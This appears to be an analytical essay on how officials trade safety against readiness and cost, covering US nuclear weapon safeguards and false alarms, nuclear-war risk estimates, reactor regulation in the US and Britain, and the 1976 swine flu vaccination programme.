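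The Navy had a better argument than most for leaving coded devices off its missiles, because submarines at sea are hard to reach by radio, especially during a war, and very hard for outsiders to seize. It added the devices to its Trident missiles only in the late 1990s. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces that change to an independent commission that reviewed nuclear safeguards between 1990 and 1992, although few public documents about the commission exist. The Cold War had also ended, so a small loss of readiness mattered less than before.

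In both cases the pressure came from outside the service that held the weapons, as one would expect if safety depended on bargaining. Sagan describes a similar pattern with safety devices inside warheads in *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's history in The American Scholar. Engineers at Sandia persuaded senior Pentagon officials to adopt the devices, often over the objections of Air Force leaders who feared a loss of readiness. It is hard to say that the services were simply wrong, because nobody has published an estimate of how many valid launch orders the locks would have blocked.

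### Launching on a warning

Bombers partly resolved the dilemma because they could take off on a doubtful warning and turn back. Berghofer quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the Air Force's chief of staff described a "Fail Safe" concept, under which the alert bombers would launch but would not continue to their targets without a further specific instruction. They would also come home if the radios failed, so an enemy who cut the radio links could stop the retaliation.

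A Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and an accurate attack might destroy many American missiles in their silos. The military therefore kept the option to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack and before the first warheads land. This option puts readiness first for missiles in silos, even though nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

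On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live screens at the American air defence headquarters and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the displays show varying numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The false warning recurred three days later. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

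An alarm alone is very poor evidence of an attack. Suppose one false alarm a year reaches senior commanders, and the yearly chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand. An alarm is then about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. If a second kind of sensor must confirm the alarm, and it wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a thousand, the odds improve to about even, which still seems a terrible basis for starting a nuclear war.

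Launching on warning would save only the missiles in silos, while submarines at sea could retaliate later. The best argument for it is that an enemy has less reason to attack silos that may be empty when the warheads arrive. But this deters an enemy only if it thinks a president might launch on warning, so the United States cannot get this deterrence without accepting some risk of launching on a false alarm.

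The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led the Air Force to build a separate site for testing warning software and to add checks on the messages its computers sent. These changes reduced the chance of a mistake, but presidents kept the option to launch quickly. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce that option's role in planning, and the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 said that the United States kept the capability but did not rely on it.

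### Sagan and his critics

Sagan built his explanation of such incidents on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators did not foresee and may not understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

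In his summary, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan argues that extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for several safeguards to fail together, and that tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. He adds organisational politics to this explanation, arguing that members' parochial interests limit what the organisation learns from accidents and near misses.

The Thule flight illustrates the first problem. Strategic Air Command sent the bomber so that nobody would mistake a loss of contact with the radar station for an attack. If the bomber had crashed onto the station, the crash would have cut contact and might well have looked like the start of a war.

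Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes another of Sagan's cases, from the Cuban missile crisis. Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were fitting nuclear warheads to missiles, but they left one Atlas missile with its test payload. At 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962 they launched it over the Pacific, following a test schedule set before the crisis. No leader in Washington knew about the launch, and the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit that could have detected it.

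More checks can also make people less careful. In August 2007, ground crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. Sagan says in his review that nobody looked closely, because everyone assumed somebody else would. The pilots flew the missiles to Louisiana thinking the warheads were conventional, and the aircraft spent more than 24 hours on runways without the usual nuclear guards. Sagan's example of poor learning is the 1980 explosion of a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas. The Air Force blamed a dead mechanic for turning on a fan, but his surviving partner disputed its account. Sagan accepts that this and other accidents also led to important improvements, including safer fuel and explosives.

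A rival group of researchers, later known as the high-reliability school, reached more hopeful conclusions. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and asked how organisations doing such dangerous work have so few disasters. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, junior staff with the authority to act on problems, and careful attention to small errors.

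Their best evidence on nuclear weapons is that none of the American accidents caused a nuclear detonation. In every incident that Sagan describes, some safeguard or person stopped the sequence of events. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it gives no date for the accident, so its supporters can attribute a long period without one to luck. Sagan concedes that the commands controlling the weapons did better than anyone "should have reasonably expected".

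Reese describes a case that supports both sides. Crews on early bombers removed the safety pins from the bomb rack during take-off and landing so that they could drop the bomb in an emergency. With the pins out, a single fault in the rack could release the weapon, and this happened near Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico and at Florence, South Carolina. A precaution against one accident had caused another, as Sagan would expect. The organisation then learned from its mistakes, and designers introduced a lock that crews can open in flight and that stays locked if it fails. On larger aircraft, two crew members are needed to open it.

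The clean record is reasonable evidence that the safeguards stop most accidents from becoming explosions, but people inside the programme didn't take it as proof. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a mid-1970s review identified four weapon systems that needed urgent evaluation because of concerns about accidental detonation. A 1986 Sandia study found that the country could not claim to take every possible action to keep its fully assembled weapons safe.

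We can learn much less from the record about the risk of launching by mistake. If each of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had a one-in-ten chance of causing a launch, there was still a 73% chance that none of them would. If the chance was one in a thousand, that figure rises to 99.7%. The fact that no launch happened therefore barely helps to distinguish a very dangerous system from a very safe one. Missile crews also get far less practice than the organisations that the high-reliability researchers studied. They have never carried out a real order to launch, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and can see what went wrong.

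### Reviews and measurements

Outsiders have twice reviewed the safeguards across the whole American system. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, chaired the first review with strong support from Senator Sam Nunn. Her committee had to consider both sides of the dilemma: safeguards against unauthorised use and "timely, reliable execution when authorised". Congress required a second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare.

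NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the second review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet received one. She noted that the Trump administration had said nothing in public about the review or acting on its findings. The public therefore cannot judge whether the review changed anything.

NTI, a non-profit organisation that Nunn co-chairs, had campaigned for the review, and in 2026 it called on every nuclear-armed country to carry out new ones that take AI into account. Berghofer also wants regular reviews, as well as more openness from Britain and France, partly because France sets out its controls in its defence code while Britain has no single public document that does so. Regular reviews would prompt officials to look for weaknesses before a failure, whereas Simon's satisficers search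 in earnest only after they miss their standard, which would be far too late for a mistaken launch.

Rather more is public about how the military measures readiness. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a 2020 instruction on testing from Strategic Command, which has replaced Strategic Air Command and also directs the missile submarines. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, sets out how planners estimate whether a warhead will reach its target:

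chance of arrival = chance of surviving until launch × chance that the weapon works × chance of getting past defences × chance of not hitting the ground on the way

The armed services separately estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Planners don't include this figure in the chance of arrival. Hayes gives an invented example in which the weapon works 90% of the time and the crew receives and acts on the order 85% of the time, so both happen 76.5% of the time. The command also grades the radio links between its airborne command posts and missile silos. A connection rate of 99% counts as fully satisfactory, and one below 96% as unacceptable.

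In the instruction, Hayes finds no matching estimate of the chance that a crew would act on a false order or launch without an order. Such an estimate may still exist, because Strategic Command withheld many of the numbers and the instruction is meant to test whether weapons work when ordered. Walske's limits cover accidental explosions, but not a working missile that a crew launches by mistake.

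Part of the reason is that readiness is easier to measure than safety. Crews simulate a Minuteman launch twice a year, stopping just short of firing, so the Air Force can count successes. It could also send crews invalid orders and count how many they reject, but it could not run nearly enough of these tests to measure a failure rate of one in a million. An institution that wants to improve its measured results may therefore give readiness more attention.

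Even the readiness figures may be less reliable than they look. Hayes cites a 1987 study by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued that no single probability could describe communications during a nuclear war, because the links would fail and recover as the attack went on. General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. Hayes fears that the measurements could make a president too confident about using nuclear weapons, but he gives no example of this happening.

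### A human decision

The United States has promised to keep people in control as it adds AI to its nuclear systems. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2025 that the country would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi had also affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

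The rule Cotton stated appears to be a fixed constraint, because he gave no error rate at which a machine could take over and named no disadvantage that would justify dropping the rule. Someone maximising expected value would be willing, at least in principle, to remove the human if a machine made fewer mistakes. The legal version is less strict. Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. Hays describes this as a policy statement, which is weaker than a prohibition.

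So far the constraint has probably done little to weaken the United States' ability to retaliate, since its submarines can do so even if a president takes time to decide. The Soviet Union had more reason to doubt that it could retaliate. In the 1980s its designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. They instead built Perimeter, which left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners therefore kept a human decision even when it could have prevented retaliation, though they gave it to officers who ranked far below the country's leaders.

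The steps before the final decision look more like a trade-off. Cotton also said that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and officials will have to weigh that speed against the risk of error. Hayes points out that the 2020 instruction has no measures of AI failures, such as the rate of false alarms, although Strategic Command may have revised it since.

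The human in the loop of the Soviet warning system in 1983 helped only because he had reasons to doubt the computer and enough time to act on them. Cotton's pledge would still be fully satisfied if a president had ten minutes and an AI system's summary of the warning instead of an hour and the raw sensor data.

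## Does anyone calculate the expected losses from nuclear risks?

To maximise expected value openly, officials would need a probability for each kind of nuclear disaster and an estimate of the harm it would do. In the defence act for 2020, Congress ordered a study of how analysts might estimate both. The National Academies, a private body that advises the American government on science, set up a committee to do it. The committee's first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed the public literature. The committee then spent seven months in classified meetings asking agencies what they estimated and how, and published an unclassified account under the same title (2024).

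The committee heard from the National Security Council, the State Department, the Joint Staff, Strategic Command and the intelligence agencies, among others. These bodies produced many analyses of narrow questions about threats, weaknesses and budgets, but the committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. Its list of methods wasn't exhaustive, so somebody may have made an estimate the committee never saw. But if none of these officials mentioned it, it is very unlikely to have guided policy.

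### What the government estimates

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency maintains the Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions' effects. The models cover blast, craters and ground shock, and their estimates of harm to people focus on whether troops could still carry out their missions. They include some civilian casualties from heat and blast, but not the effects on the economy, government or society. The National Academies committee concluded that the models covered only part of the consequences.

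The omissions are large. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, windows broke over an area nearly 16 times that of serious structural damage, but Cold War planners rarely modelled glass injuries because they didn't consider them militarily important. Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight for years and put hundreds of millions of people at risk of starvation, according to climate studies that the National Academies committee reviewed. An expected-value maximiser who used the Pentagon's models would therefore greatly underestimate the loss from a nuclear war.

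The agency's modellers know about these gaps, but told the committee that nobody had asked them to fill any except the one on electromagnetic pulse. Their models help planners choose targets and predict damage, which they can do without knowing how much harm a war would do worldwide.

Strategic Command assesses the likelihood of nuclear deterrence failing with a tool called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure. Its analysts update their assessments of each nuclear-armed adversary daily and contribute to a weekly report to the Secretary of Defense. They briefed the president directly at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. But the tool is qualitative, so it gives no probability to multiply by a loss. Its terms of reference also exclude accidental and inadvertent launches, minor conflicts, and new technologies such as cyber weapons and AI. It therefore leaves out the mistakes that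 Sagan worried about, even though the command would be responsible for many of them.

The Department of Homeland Security comes closer to a full calculation of expected losses for nuclear terrorism. It lists scenarios, estimates the probability and consequences of each, and can add up the results. But the National Academies committee couldn't tell how this work influenced strategy, and reported that other agencies either did not know about it or dismissed it.

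### Would an overall figure help?

The committee itself was wary of a single number, writing that the result of an overall analysis "may have little or no policy relevance", chiefly because there is so little direct evidence. Analysts can estimate the risk of earthquakes from past earthquakes, but the risk of nuclear war depends on what people intend, what they believe about each other, and how they respond to each other's precautions. Specialists disagree about whether building missile defences makes nuclear war more or less likely. The committee added that decision-makers have different attitudes to risk, and that some might be unwilling or unable to take such large uncertainties into account.

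These are good reasons to distrust the total, but a maximiser doesn't need it. Someone deciding whether to buy a better radiation detector needs to know only how much it would reduce the risk. The National Academies committee similarly recommended risk analysis for comparing investments or deciding which nuclear facilities to inspect. The disagreement over missile defences is a bigger problem for a maximiser, who can't choose, even with unlimited money, without knowing whether a measure increases or reduces the risk.

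Scouras (2021), a member of the committee, went further in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calling it "inappropriate" to multiply likelihood by consequences for nuclear war because the product hides the difference between an unlikely catastrophe and a likelier but smaller disaster. This is an objection to the decision rule as well as to the data, since someone who optimises expected outcomes ignores that difference on purpose.

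### Estimates from outside government

Some researchers have tried to calculate the probability of nuclear war anyway. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, uses probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways a system can fail and estimates the probability of each step. Counting how often events went part of the way towards a nuclear war gives an analyst more data than the single fact that none has happened in seventy years.

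In a chapter of Scouras's book, Hellman uses Concorde to illustrate how a clean safety record can mislead. No Concorde crashed until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. But the aircraft's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied those partial failures could have seen before the crash that the record was misleading.

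In 2008 Hellman estimated a 0.2% to 1% chance per year that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. In a later chapter he puts the risk that deterrence fails at around 1% a year, which would give a child born today a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years. He argues that even a very rough figure is useful because it can distinguish an acceptable risk of one in 100 million a year from an unacceptable risk of 1%.

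The weakness is in the later steps, which nobody has observed, so Hellman's probabilities for them are little better than guesses. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a probability of about 25% that the crew would have used it, partly because one of the two officers wanted to. For a 1999 confrontation in Kosovo, his first estimate is a 50% probability that a British general would obey an order that risked combat with Russian troops, because one of the two generals involved was willing to take the risk.

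Participants in the Cuban missile crisis also disagreed about the risk. President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in 100. If such a crisis happens once in 50 years, Kennedy's estimate implies a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.7% to 1%, assuming any war would have become nuclear, and Bundy's implies at most 0.02%.

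Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a more detailed model of one route to war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles. They followed the American warning procedure. Operators first hold a conference to examine a signal from one kind of sensor. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, they hold a more serious conference, and if they have high confidence in the warning they bring in the president. In its simplest form, the model is

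yearly rate of mistaken launches = serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

The model also allows for crises, when a signal from a single sensor might be enough, and for a terrorist bomb that looks like the start of an attack. Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range of values and sampled from those ranges 10,000 times.

| Assumption about leaders | Median yearly risk | Mean yearly risk | Middle 90% of results |
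|---|---|---|---|
| They might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would believe one only during a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the four-level example, a maximiser would buy no protection at 0.02% and the most expensive level at 7%, so the estimate can't determine how much protection to buy.

The range is so wide largely because of four inputs: how long leaders have to decide, how many serious false alarms occur, whether the apparent attack comes from distant silos or nearby submarines, and how likely leaders are to launch. The data on false alarms cover only 1977 to 1983, when American operators held 43 to 255 of the first kind of conference a year and either none or two of the second. The military has not released figures since the mid-1980s.

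There is even less evidence about how leaders would respond. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider launching, in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket. For events that had never happened, they started by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times the event could have happened and didn't. With a single case, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, and readers who think presidents are very reluctant to start a nuclear war would choose a much lower probability.

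The historical record is only a weak check on the model. No mistaken launch occurred in the 37 years it covers, but with 95% confidence this rules out only a yearly risk above about 8%. The researchers advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

The model is more helpful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did so, or if both kept their forces at lower alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. But the researchers' own institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, cautioned that somebody should first analyse how these steps would affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war. The model covers mistakes but not deliberate war, so anyone who wanted to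 choose submarine patrols by expected value would also need Strategic Command's tool, which covers deliberate war and excludes mistakes.

### Reactors: a limit first

Analysts routinely calculate expected losses for civil nuclear power. According to the National Academies committee, they made important progress in formalising probabilistic risk assessment during the 1970s, initially to study reactor safety. Reactors suit the method because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in one in 1,000 of those cases, and nobody restores power in time in one in ten of those. This sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 200,000 years. Analysts add up thousands of such sequences and estimate how much radiation would escape and whom it would reach.

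US law doesn't let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, use these results to maximise expected value throughout. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The court struck down the Commission's rule on upgrades to existing plants because the rule was unclear on this point. It also held that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and that the Commission may weigh costs when it demands more than adequate protection.

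Adequate protection is an aspiration level, because a plant must reach it whatever the cost. The Commission has never defined it as a single number. It presumes that a plant complying with the regulations provides adequate protection, and otherwise relies on the judgement of its staff and commissioners. Those judgements may well take some account of cost without anyone admitting it, because no commissioner could set the required level so high that every reactor in the country had to close.

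The Commission published numerical safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying promptly in other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. Commission staff also use a simpler guide, that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. These goals help staff judge when further improvements would achieve little, but they do not legally define adequate protection. Like the Army's 1950s limits for accidental explosions, the goals start from risks that people already live with. The Commission did not derive them by comparing the costs and benefits of safer plants.

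### Costs and benefits second

Once a plant provides adequate protection, the Commission's backfit rule generally requires staff who want the owner to make a further change to show that it would increase safety substantially and that the added protection justifies the cost. The Commission rewrote the rule along these lines in 1988, and the same court upheld it the next year.

To compare safety with money, staff put a price on radiation exposure, measured in person-rem (the total dose across everyone exposed). Guidance from 2022 sets the price at $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident by one in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 20 years, and the accident would expose the population to 5 million person-rem. The valve would prevent an expected 1,000 person-rem, worth $5.2 million. Staff would also count avoided property damage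 and discount future benefits.

This is expected-value reasoning, except that the backfit rule also requires a substantial gain in safety. The Commission may therefore have to reject a small, cheap improvement that an expected-value maximiser would make.

The response to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan shows how much depends on the stage at which the Commission considers a measure. In March 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for a disaster that cut off power and cooling. It classed this as necessary for adequate protection, so nobody had to show that the benefits exceeded the cost. Its staff also recommended filters to trap radioactive material if operators had to vent certain older reactors. They treated the filters as going beyond adequate protection, and the benefits they could measure in dollars were less than the cost. The staff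 argued for the filters on other grounds, such as adding another layer of defence, but the commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

Fukushima gave both satisficers and maximisers a reason to require the portable equipment. The commissioners' decision on filters is easier to interpret because it was consistent with the staff's calculation, even though it followed a major accident.

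### The 2025 executive order

In his executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump complained that the Commission had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the costs. He told it to issue final revised regulations within 18 months and to decide on applications for new reactors by fixed deadlines. The following month he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. This matters for the first stage because adequate protection depends heavily on the commissioners' judgement. But a president can't amend the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, so adequate protection remains a legal requirement.

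The order could change the second stage even if estimates of how often reactors fail stay the same. It directed the Commission to reconsider the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. Under that assumption, tiny doses to millions of people add up to many expected cancers. If the Commission decided that small doses are harmless, the estimated benefit of many safeguards would shrink, and fewer would pass the cost test.

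The order also sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear power by 2050, and it came from a new administration rather than a new risk assessment. This fits the bargaining account better, although a maximiser would make the same change if new evidence about radiation justified it. The order's supporters could reply that the old calculations left out the benefits of building more reactors.

### The British version

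British law requires operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Regulators later added an upper limit, above which they will not normally tolerate a risk whatever the benefits, and a lower limit, below which they do not usually press for further reductions.

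The first two rows below come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most British workplaces. The third comes from the *Safety Assessment Principles* of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates British reactors and describes its figures as targets rather than legal limits.

| Risk | Upper figure, per year | Lower figure, per year |
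|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at a nuclear site that eventually kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Between the two figures, operators have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth:

refuse a safeguard only if its cost > d × the expected harm it would prevent

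An expected-value maximiser would set d, the ratio of cost to benefit above which an operator may reject a safety measure, at 1. In evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a d of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. British operators should therefore spend more on safety than a maximiser would, and more still as the risk approaches the upper limit. Even when the risk is below the lower threshold, the law still requires operators to make cheap improvements.

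In the four-level example, suppose a regulator insists that losses in a disaster stay below 5,000, which makes level 2 compulsory. If the chance of disaster is 1%, moving up to level 3 costs another 15 and prevents an expected loss of 30, so it is justified under both the American and the British approach. Level 4 costs a further 60 and prevents an expected loss of only 9. Neither an American regulator nor a British one using a d of 3 would require it, but a British regulator using a d of 10 would, because 60 is less than 10 times 9.

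Regulators in both countries therefore set a threshold first and optimise afterwards. The threshold protects people near a plant even when the cost-benefit calculations are wrong or would justify leaving them at high risk. Optimising afterwards identifies worthwhile improvements that Simon's satisficer would miss because the plant already meets the threshold.

Regulators can calculate expected losses for reactors, while nobody does so for nuclear war, partly because the data on reactors are better. Another reason is probably that someone has an interest in insisting on the calculation for reactors. The owner of an American reactor pays for upgrades and can challenge the Commission in court if it ignores the backfit rule. The Pentagon's modellers don't answer to anyone with a similar interest, and they were still waiting for a requirement to estimate what a nuclear war would do to society.

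## Did health officials follow the calculations when they had them?

Epidemics suit expected-value calculation better than nuclear wars do, because the world has been through many of them and a vaccine has a price. In 1976, 2002 and 2014, American officials had to decide how far to guard against an outbreak that might never happen, and each time researchers tried to estimate the expected harms and benefits. Officials made the 1976 decision six months before the relevant study came out, and the 2002 decision about a week before its study did. They had the third study when they wrote their rules, but the consultants who produced it had mostly avoided saying how likely a disaster was.

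### Swine flu

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, and one recruit died after an overnight hike. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four of the cases, including the fatal one, as swine flu. Experts believed that a related virus had caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed about 450,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies against swine flu. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits. Nobody found it spreading outside the base.

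*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) uses interviews and official files to reconstruct what followed. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote it after a new Secretary of Health asked them for lessons. On 10 March the government's outside advisers on vaccines agreed that a pandemic was possible. The chapter *Sencer Decides* reports that most of them privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but that nobody argued for a figure at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

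David Sencer, the director of the CDC, finished an "action memorandum" three days later. Lynn (1976), in *Swine Influenza Program Meeting*, a briefing for President Ford from his budget director, included the full text. Sencer set out four options:

| Option | New federal spending | Sencer's view of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No extraordinary action | None | Left to drug companies, states and consumers |
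| Minimum response | Up to $40 million | Probably about half the population |
| Programme run by government alone | $190 million | Higher, but uneven |
| Government and private doctors together | $134 million | The most people protected |

He recommended the last option, which aimed to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, but he gave no probability and did not estimate how many deaths each option would prevent. An expected-value maximiser would have needed both figures to judge whether going beyond the minimum response was worth another $94 million.

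On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He then offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts, but nobody came. That afternoon he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

### The reasoning behind the memorandum

Sencer's main argument against doing nothing was that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is very close to minimax regret, since he compared the two mistakes the government could make and chose the smaller one. One can reproduce the comparison with figures from his own memorandum, which put the cost of the 1968–69 flu pandemic at $3.2 billion. Suppose vaccination would have halved the cost of a similar pandemic:

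| Choice | Loss without a pandemic | Loss in a pandemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | $0 | $3,200 million | $1,466 million |
| Programme | $134 million | $1,734 million | $134 million |

Minimax regret favours the programme. Worst-case avoidance does too, because the worst case would cost $1,734 million with the programme and $3,200 million without it. An expected-value maximiser would favour the programme only if the chance of a pandemic were above about 8%, which is the programme's $134 million cost divided by the $1,600 million that vaccination would save in a pandemic. Some advisers privately put the chance above that figure and others put it below, so if they had compared estimates, they might have found that they disagreed about the decision as well as the odds.

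Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, used an even simpler table. *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg's closing chapter, describes its four combinations of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme. Only a pandemic without a programme did avoidable harm to public health. On this table vaccination is never worse than doing nothing, so all the decision rules would recommend it. But this result depends on leaving out money and side effects. *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977), a report from Congress's audit office, found that cost overruns had diverted funds from venereal disease control and school immunisation.

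Officials were also thinking about blame. According to *Sencer Decides*, one of two senior colleagues warned Sencer how it would sound if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, asked about the probability and was told it was "unknown". He then wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He told Neustadt and Fineberg that an unknown probability had to be more than zero, which was enough for action, because no government could face the voters after declining to act on a chance of 2% or 5%. A White House (1976) memorandum of 23 March described infection as "likely to result in a fatality", although only one of the infected recruits had died.

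But fear of blame doesn't by itself explain why they chose to vaccinate everyone. Ford's advisers warned him that he could not win politically, because people would remember their sore arms if no pandemic came and would think he had done too little if one did. CDC staff also expected trouble either way. Neustadt and Fineberg found no party politics in Ford's decision, and put more weight on health officials who saw a chance to promote preventive medicine. Blame probably mattered because being blamed for deaths was so much worse than being blamed for waste. An official who fears blame for deaths more will reason much as Sencer did, even if he measures regret by damage to his reputation rather than harm to the public.

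### The study that came too late

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a cost-benefit analysis on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. They estimated the chance and severity of an epidemic with the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. An epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took preventive action. They assumed that the vaccine would cost 50 cents for each person in the target group and that giving it would cost another 50 cents.

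With a 10% chance of an epidemic, they found that offering vaccine to the entire population would not bring the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted. Acceptance matters because a government that buys vaccine for a whole group also pays for the people who never turn up. If the benefits rise in proportion to both the chance of an epidemic and the share of people vaccinated, while the costs stay fixed, their result implies a simple rule:

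break-even probability = 5.9% ÷ share of the target group that accepts

If everyone accepted vaccination, the programme would be worthwhile above a probability of about 6%. In a Gallup poll at the end of August, 53% of Americans said they intended to get vaccinated, which would raise the threshold to about 11%. The programme reached just over 40 million civilians, a little more than a quarter of adults, which would put the threshold above 20%. These figures are rough because the poll and the programme covered somewhat different age groups from the study, but they suggest that the government needed either a high probability or a public very willing to be vaccinated.

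By October the programme was closer to what Schoenbaum and colleagues had recommended, though for a different reason. Officials had planned to give each person one dose, but field trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, so the campaign began with adults only. Sencer and Millar later observed that scientists now think young children spread much of the flu, which would make leaving them out less attractive than it looked in 1976.

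### A probability that could not fall

No further outbreak appeared that spring or summer, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was flu season. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had supported Ford's plan in March, proposed storing the vaccine and training volunteers to vaccinate whole districts if the virus returned. Sencer objected that flu might spread across the country in less than two months, but a vaccination campaign would take two or three months and each person would need another two weeks to develop immunity. State officials added that their plans had gone too far to change. Most of the advisers sided with them.

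When Ford reviewed the programme on 19 July, he asked Theodore Cooper, the Assistant Secretary for Health, whether their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, an unknown probability cannot fall. If Cooper had said 10% in March, he would have had to give Ford a lower number in July.

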